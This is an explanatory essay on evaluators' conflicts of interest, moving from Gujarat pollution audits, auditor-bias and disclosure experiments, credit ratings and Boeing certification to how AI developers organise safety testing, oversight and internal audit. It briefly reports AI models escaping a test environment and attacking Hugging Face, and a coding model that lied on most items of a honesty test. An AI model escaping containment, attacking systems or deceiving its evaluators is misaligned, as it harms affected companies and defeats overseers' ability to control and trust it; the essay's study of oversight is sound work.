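Experts who trained in different places and run their own tests still have a reason to call a company's home battery safe if the company pays them and decides which of them to hire next year.

### How incentives reach a judgment

Evaluators most directly come to share the incentives of those they assess when the assessed party pays them. If a battery company pays a laboratory only after seeing its report, the laboratory risks its fee by reporting a fault. Payment in advance removes that risk, but the laboratory may still hope for repeat work, and a reputation for leniency can attract other manufacturers.

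The prospect of a future job affects individuals more than firms. A tester who hopes to join the engineering department next spring has a reason to be agreeable even if the laboratory has more business than it can handle. Shared bonuses and equity can affect judgment even when nobody has power over the evaluator. An inspector who owns shares in the battery company loses money if the launch slips, and employees who test an AI developer's models while holding its shares are in a similar position. Inspectors can also be loyal without a financial stake. One who has eaten lunch with the engineers for five years may hate to tell them that their design failed.

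Any of these shared incentives may lead an evaluator to shade a finding deliberately or to be biased without noticing. An inspector might measure 95 degrees and deliberately write down 75. Another might suspect a faulty sensor and repeat the test after an alarming reading, but accept a reassuring one at once, and sincerely believe that the result is fair.

Whether bias is deliberate affects which remedies can work. Suppose a false report brings its writer a gain *G*, and the writer expects to be exposed with probability *p* and to lose *L* if that happens. A calculating evaluator will report honestly if *pL* is greater than *G*, so an organisation can deter deliberate shading with more checks or heavier penalties. An evaluator who does not notice their own bias never makes this calculation. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*,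 call the process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on deliberate shading of findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

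The rules included several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

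Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different market. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

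- **Random assignment.** The researchers allocated an auditor to each plant, which could not choose another.
- **Central payment at a fixed fee.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, whatever they reported. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. They checked a random 20% of readings. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
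- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy with an index:

Δ = ½ × (average gap for water pollutants + average gap for air pollutants)

Each gap is the auditor's reading minus the back-check reading, divided by the standard deviation of back-check readings for that pollutant. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would have gaps of 0.

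Back-checking one reading in five can be a serious threat to an auditor who invents readings. If an auditor invented readings for ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the back-checks, 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. If plants had been controlling their emissions to stay just within the law, the back-check readings would have clustered in that range too. Auditors also reported some very clean plants as only just compliant, presumably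 because it cost less to make up a reading than to take one.

Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings under the old system were within the limits, but auditors reported nearly 85% as compliant. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' readings for boiler smoke still clustered below the limit more than the back-checks did.

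Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the result arose because more honest firms joined the new system. It is also evidence against the idea that higher income made auditors honest, because a firm had that income while auditing plants under both systems. A stricter comparison, which subtracted the back-check readings, gave a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

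Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. The researchers thought those readings were genuine, but limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% reduced the estimate to 0.11.

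The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants cut pollution because they had much more to fear from honest audits. The regulator's files show that it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Where a regulator ignores bad reports, the same reform might improve the reports without reducing pollution.

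Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they tested the parts as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. The parts also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If they were randomly assigned but paid less than the work costs, they still could not afford to do it properly.

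There is weaker evidence on two parts of the new system. Reported pollution under it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

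The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have started bribing the people doing the back-checks. About 30% of plants submitted no audit each year. The researchers estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. Even so, the random allocation of plants and the independent measurements make this unusually strong evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks evaluators can change what they report.

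### Bias that survives a reward for accuracy

Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known they had not taken a reading. Financial auditors more often have to judge something uncertain, such as the value of a brand. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can put aside a client's interests in such cases.

Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company more when they worked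 for it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Years of experience made no difference.

The effect was modest, but the auditors had no money at stake and never met a client. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

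In the second experiment, 112 people took part in groups of four, each with a buyer of a company, its seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same background report. The agents advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenter their own estimate of the company's value. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure. The private estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

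The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. The agents had also read their clients' valuations beforehand, which might have affected their estimates, but the difference between the two sides remained after the researchers allowed for this.

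Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned money. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some depended on the client for future business. These arrangements did not significantly change the agents' private estimates. But the experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It shows that bias can occur without a financial stake, but it does not show that financial stakes are harmless.

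A third experiment, in which every agent received a fixed fee, again found a gap between sellers' and buyers' agents. The gap was not significantly larger when agents had got to know their clients. The agents were also overconfident, as 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

Moore and colleagues conclude that an evaluator may have to give up partisan roles, because trying to be objective is not enough. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence. The reward was only $3, nobody faced a lawsuit, and some participants may have stuck to their public statements in private to seem consistent. But professionals also make public statements that they may later want to stand by, so the same desire for consistency could affect their private judgments too.

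The experiments are compatible with the results from Gujarat. Auditors there could avoid most false reports by taking a measurement and recording it, and the reform also ended their dependence on the plant. The agents in the laboratory kept their clients and had to judge something no instrument could measure. Paying for accuracy is therefore more promising when evaluators report the temperature of a battery cell than when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An evaluator who has to make that judgement should not also help the company persuade a regulator.

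### How disclosure can make advice worse

Many organisations disclose a conflict of interest but leave it in place. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure requires little of an organisation, and it seems to let readers decide how far to trust the advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can have the opposite of its intended effect. In the main experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was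 accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was high. The advice sheet disclosed this second incentive to some estimators but not to others.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

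The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised advisers' suggested values by $4, but estimators increased their discount by less than $2.50. With disclosure, their estimates were significantly less accurate, and they earned less while their advisers earned more.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments. A later replication, in which people gave advice on house prices, again found more biased advice with disclosure. The replication alone showed little effect on recipients' estimates, but analysed together with the original, it showed that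 disclosure left recipients financially worse off.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes an experiment in which advisers earned a reward if people chose the worse of two lotteries. The share of people who followed this bad recommendation rose from 52% when advisers kept the reward quiet to 81% when they disclosed it, although disclosure made people trust the advice less. People felt uncomfortable depriving the adviser of the reward. Compliance was much lower when a third party disclosed the conflict instead.

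In six experiments reported in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) found that requiring advisers to disclose a conflict damaged their relationship with the people they advised, even though their advice was good. A reader who learns only that an evaluator has a conflict may discount a sound report too much or a biased one too little.

Other studies are more favourable to disclosure. In experiments by Koch and Schmidt, it reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and recipients learned how good earlier advice had been. Church and Kuang found a similar benefit when recipients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. The advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any answer outside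 it was a lie, whereas a doctor or an auditor can usually defend biased advice as an honest judgment. Cain helped to run the original experiments, so he is partly defending his own work, but the designs do differ in this respect.

Reputation can help limit self-serving advice without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found little such advice in experiments where clients could use advisers' reputations to choose between them. When the researchers introduced disclosure, advisers gave biased advice that was hard for clients to detect.

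Professional norms may matter too. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought they should put clients first, and increased it where self-interest was the norm. Cain and Banker object that in some of these experiments the medical advisers knew their recommendation was clearly worse, while the financial advisers had room for doubt.

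Outside the laboratory, disclosure may have little effect in either direction. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) studied just over 1,900 patients at an American hospital, some of whom received a letter before their appointment disclosing their doctor's financial ties to industry. Many patients took in the information, but the letters did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or the number of missed appointments. A company's board can look for another evaluator more easily than a sick patient can look for another doctor, so disclosure is most useful to the board before it appoints one.

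### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the company issuing a bond usually chose and paid the agency that rated it. Agencies gave high ratings to many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of loans or bonds, and later downgraded them. The downgrades alone do not show that payment distorted the ratings, because the agencies might have used poor models or failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

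Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of incentives. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that the team that monitored CDOs made more accurate judgments than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and that the difference between their judgments predicted future downgrades. Because both teams belonged to the same agency, a general lack of expertise there cannot easily explain the difference, although the monitoring team may sometimes have had newer information.

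Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods would not explain this pattern, though they might account for some difference across all companies.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which issuers had to pay up front. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee after an unwelcome rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. Later American legislation restricted what other services agencies could sell to companies they rated, but still let issuers choose their agency.

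### Boeing employees who certified aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their employers' designs. These employees know the aircraft well, and in 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But employees who certify Boeing's aircraft depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and work alongside the people whose designs they judge.

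Under an older system, the FAA appointed such employees individually and dealt with them directly. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose and supervised the unit's members. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led to several investigations of this arrangement.

In 2020 the transportation committee of the House of Representatives published findings that included an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the certification staff who responded reported "undue pressure" and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator, which gave Boeing a direct financial stake in the answer to a safety question. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general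 concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough.

The survey does not show how often the staff gave in to pressure, or that pressure caused the crashes. Investigators also found that FAA engineers lacked important information about the flight-control software involved in both accidents. Certifiers with greater independence would have needed it too.

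A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual members of such units and makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for interference. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

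In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for several alleged violations. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If this is true, a legal ban had not removed the pressure, but a member of the unit had still recorded an unwelcome finding.

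### Choosing remedies

An organisation can remove some conflicts directly, for example by barring evaluators from owning shares in the assessed company and by not tying their bonuses to launch dates. For other conflicts, the remedy needs to address the specific way the incentive reaches the evaluators. Paying rating agencies upfront dealt with the incentive created by the fee for one rating, but the agencies still had a reason to please clients who might hire them again. The law on Boeing's unit made it riskier to interfere with the unit's work, although Boeing still paid its members' salaries.

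The old system in Gujarat rotated evaluators by limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but false reports were common despite this limit. A firm that had to leave one plant still needed other plants to hire it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where evaluators need time to learn a client's records.

A cooling-off period prevents people from moving straight between an evaluator and a company it assesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such periods for moves in both directions, along with standard contract terms that stop companies from choosing an auditor for its favourable views. The period has to be long enough that a future job no longer seems like a reward for a recent report, but a long one may discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators.

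| Remedy | Route it blocks | Cost or drawback | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party payment | Payment by the assessed party, if the fee does not depend on the result | Needs a fund and someone to run it; fees in Gujarat nearly doubled | Strong as part of the Gujarat package, but not tested alone |
| Random assignment | Hope of repeat work, and shopping for a lenient evaluator | May send someone who lacks the right expertise or must learn the client's work from scratch | Strong as part of the Gujarat package, but not tested alone |
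| Rotation | Loyalty, and repeat work from the same client | Loses experience | Weak; a three-year limit did not prevent false reports in Gujarat |
| Cooling-off periods | Future employment | Makes recruitment harder | Weak; rests mainly on expert recommendation |
| Disclosure | None directly, though it can help a board choose another evaluator | Cheap, but can increase bias and the pressure to follow bad advice | Many experiments, with mixed results |
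| Back-checks | Deliberate shading by any route, where someone can repeat the measurement | Needs a second independent team | Strong as part of the Gujarat package, with weaker evidence of a separate effect |

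## Setting up an internal safety evaluation team at an AI developer

At an AI developer, the employees who test models for dangerous capabilities have better access to them than any outsider, but they work for the company that wants to sell the models. How much this conflict of interest affects their findings depends on who reviews their work, who can overrule them and how the company pays them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published some of this information.

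### Who tests, who reviews and who decides

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief scientist, as Responsible Scaling Officer.

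After the two executives approve the report, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, along with the internal criticism and the decision. The trust is a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who appoint some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report themselves only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on a comparison with the risks other developers' models already pose.

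In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of revisions). Without such a request, Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

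Anthropic also relies on its staff to notice problems. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a director. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), senior management can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) said in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Anthropic's policy gives its board no comparable role in an ordinary release,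 although any board can overrule its chief executive.

The people below these committees changed repeatedly in 2026. In February, OpenAI recruited a new Head of Preparedness from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In July, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face.

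OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks. Each may know their own subject better than a general team would, but the Hugging Face attack combined hacking with a loss of control, so somebody has to put the findings together. OpenAI's answer implies that this is Jain's job, while Constantin concluded that no single team still had a complete view of the risks.

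Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, tests are meant to warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Staff then write a response plan, which internal councils at Google DeepMind or Google review and approve. Google's technical reports on Gemini from that period also describe "assurance evaluations", which employees outside the model's development team run. The developers learn the general findings but never see the test questions, so they cannot train the model to pass.

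| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Internal experts, with some outside testers | Specialist teams under the head of safety | Developers, plus a separate assurance team |
| Who reviews them | Other employees and sometimes outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management | Councils approve response plans; who has the last word on a release is not public |
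| What reaches the board | Report, internal criticism and decision, after approval | A committee oversees decisions and can delay a release; what it receives is not public | Not public |
| Rules on evaluators' shares | Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest; rules for staff are not public | Not public | Not public |
| How often management rejects safety advice | Not public | Not public | Not public |

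### What replaced OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to July 2023. The team did research rather than test models before release, but it depended on the rest of the company in the same way as an evaluation team.

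After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

Later that month the board formed the Safety and Security Committee. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, which meant he would help oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, when the board made it an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

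Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His background lets him follow technical arguments that an ordinary director might not understand. He also thinks outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify, but they cannot yet judge the committee that way because its discussions are private.

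OpenAI has replaced its central research team, Superalignment, with specialists spread across the company, and added a board committee above them. The committee can delay a release, which the Superalignment team never could, but it has to rely on the specialists for its evidence.

### Incentives that evaluators share with product teams

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares. If an evaluator holds shares worth $2 million, and a month's delay to a major release would lower the share price by 3%, a finding that causes the delay would cost the evaluator $60,000. Shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster could ruin the company. But this incentive is too weak, because shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, while people outside the company would suffer most of the harm.

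Equity can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. It also bars outside reviewers of its risk reports, and their superiors, from having a financial interest in the company. Its policy has no similar rule for the employees who write the reports.

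Release deadlines affect how thoroughly evaluators can test a model. They have to draw out its best performance, for example by giving it several attempts or asking it to reason step by step, and a rushed test can make a dangerous model look weak. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy in 2024, it found that some tests had left out such basic techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. In response, it extended the required interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

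In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general alleges that the company's culture prioritises growth and rapid development over safety, and counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Evaluators also compete with product teams for computing power, and even an unbiased evaluator can produce a reassuring result if they get too little. If a model behaves dangerously in a random 5% of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 79% for 30 runs but only 14% for three. Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for providing sufficient resources. But neither its policy nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies with AI laws,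 reserves a fixed amount of computing power for evaluation.

The developers also write the thresholds that their employees test. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said that it had created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause, at great commercial cost, if its systems crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

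Dropping the commitment to stop made honest measurement easier, because a frank evaluator no longer risks halting the company. But it also means that a bad result has less effect. In an online discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. An employee who joined on that understanding could not have prevented the change.

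Evaluators may also fear for their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he was told in his exit call that he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies this and says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information.

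Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. The former employees also warned that the dismissals were discouraging their colleagues from speaking. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because an employee who does not know exactly what they are allowed to disclose may decide to tell outside evaluators nothing.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of departing from its own Preparedness Framework. In Gallagher's account of the group's case, the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report on the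 model that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for this kind of autonomy.

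Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, both concluded that the wording was clear. Their agreement adds little evidence, since both were interpreting the same text. OpenAI's reading does have a sensible rationale, because a model that cannot pursue a goal for long has fewer opportunities to do harm on its own initiative. A company also may not discover that it drafted a rule badly until it applies it.

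The weakness in OpenAI's reply is that nobody can reliably measure autonomy, so safeguards that apply only once someone has shown that a model is autonomous may never apply. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The same approach to autonomy would have triggered the safeguards. OpenAI therefore had a more cautious option, although this does not settle what the Preparedness Framework required.

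The dispute shows a conflict of interest, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, rated the model and earned the revenue from the release. It does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex harmed anyone. No independent body could settle the question beforehand. California law now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so a court might eventually have to interpret such wording. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Gallagher cites a valuation of $730 billion for OpenAI.

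Other developers have also interpreted their rules in their own favour. Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about safety tests, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. xAI had a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. One week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not cover such models.

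### What internal auditors could check

An internal auditor at OpenAI could have found out when the company adopted its reading of the rule, who approved it, and whether those people already knew GPT-5.3-Codex's rating, without having to decide how dangerous the model was. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2024 that AI developers need an internal audit function, which could find ineffective practices, tell the board about them, and give employees someone to approach with concerns. Gomez and colleagues later worked out how developers could organise one, and sorted its work into three levels.

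| Level | Example of a question for the auditor | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for help with biological weapons measure what the company says they measure? | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change | High |
| System | Would the security team notice someone copying an unreleased model? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, and had they seen the bad results? | Slowest | Low |

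Gomez and colleagues warn developers against buying only a governance audit, which is cheap and rarely delays a release. Their example is Equifax, the American credit bureau that hackers broke into in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and a policy for handling incidents, but had not fixed security flaws it knew about. An auditor who read only the policies could have given it a good report. System audits can show that a developer would catch misuse of its model, but not how often misuse succeeds or whether the developer should have released the model at all.

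The developer also has to choose between in-house and outside auditors. In-house auditors know the company and can see secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may dismiss their work as self-assessment. Auditors who come from the safety team may also have to audit controls they helped design. An outside firm brings experience from other industries and can start quickly, but it knows less about the developer's technology and may hope to sell the developer consulting services. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

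Gomez and colleagues favour "co-sourcing", in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The head can keep the most sensitive material inside and let the specialists work from checked answers to their questions. This protects secrets but makes it harder to trace findings back to their evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mostly on the company's answers about a list of assumptions and did not inspect the underlying evidence. If an audit report includes both findings the specialists verified themselves and findings based on the company's answers, it should state which are which.

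Auditors can look at four kinds of information. Policies and organisation charts show how the company should work, and internal reports and design documents show how managers believe it works. Auditors need interviews and incident records, as well as technical material such as test results, logs and code, to find out what actually happens. Developers have good reason to restrict the technical material, because a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. Gomez and colleagues suggest several compromises, including time-limited access and "clean rooms", which are closed workspaces for examining sensitive material.

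### How often to audit, and the objections

Most industries audit their riskiest activities about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models have been released roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about two releases in three. Full quarterly audits would cover more releases, but they would take safety staff away from their own work. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives more limited assurance. It would fit between releases 110 days apart, but not between the two Gemini models that, according to Gallagher, Google released within a week of each other in February 2026.

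The developer can audit different things on different schedules. A yearly audit may be enough for the rules on who approves a release. An unexpected jump in capability or a serious incident should lead to a rapid review. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether every training run has monitoring switched on, as long as someone also checks the software.

One of three objections that Schuett himself raised is that audits slow a company down, so a competitor without them may release first. A company can reduce the delay by auditing a test procedure before the model is ready, so that only the results remain to be checked. But some delay is necessary to find mistakes before release.

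A second difficulty is that few people understand both auditing and the testing of advanced AI, and many who do already work for a developer. Co-sourcing makes it easier to find specialists, but in such a small field they may have the same training and assumptions as the team they audit. The shortage matters less at the system and governance levels, where auditors can use methods from cybersecurity and finance.

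The objection about founders is harder to answer, because an internal auditor's reporting line to the board helps only if the board can stand up to the people who run the company. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a co-founder, in November 2023. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt during those days, so many employees had money at stake, though that doesn't show why they supported Altman. An auditor at such a company might reasonably doubt that the board would protect them.

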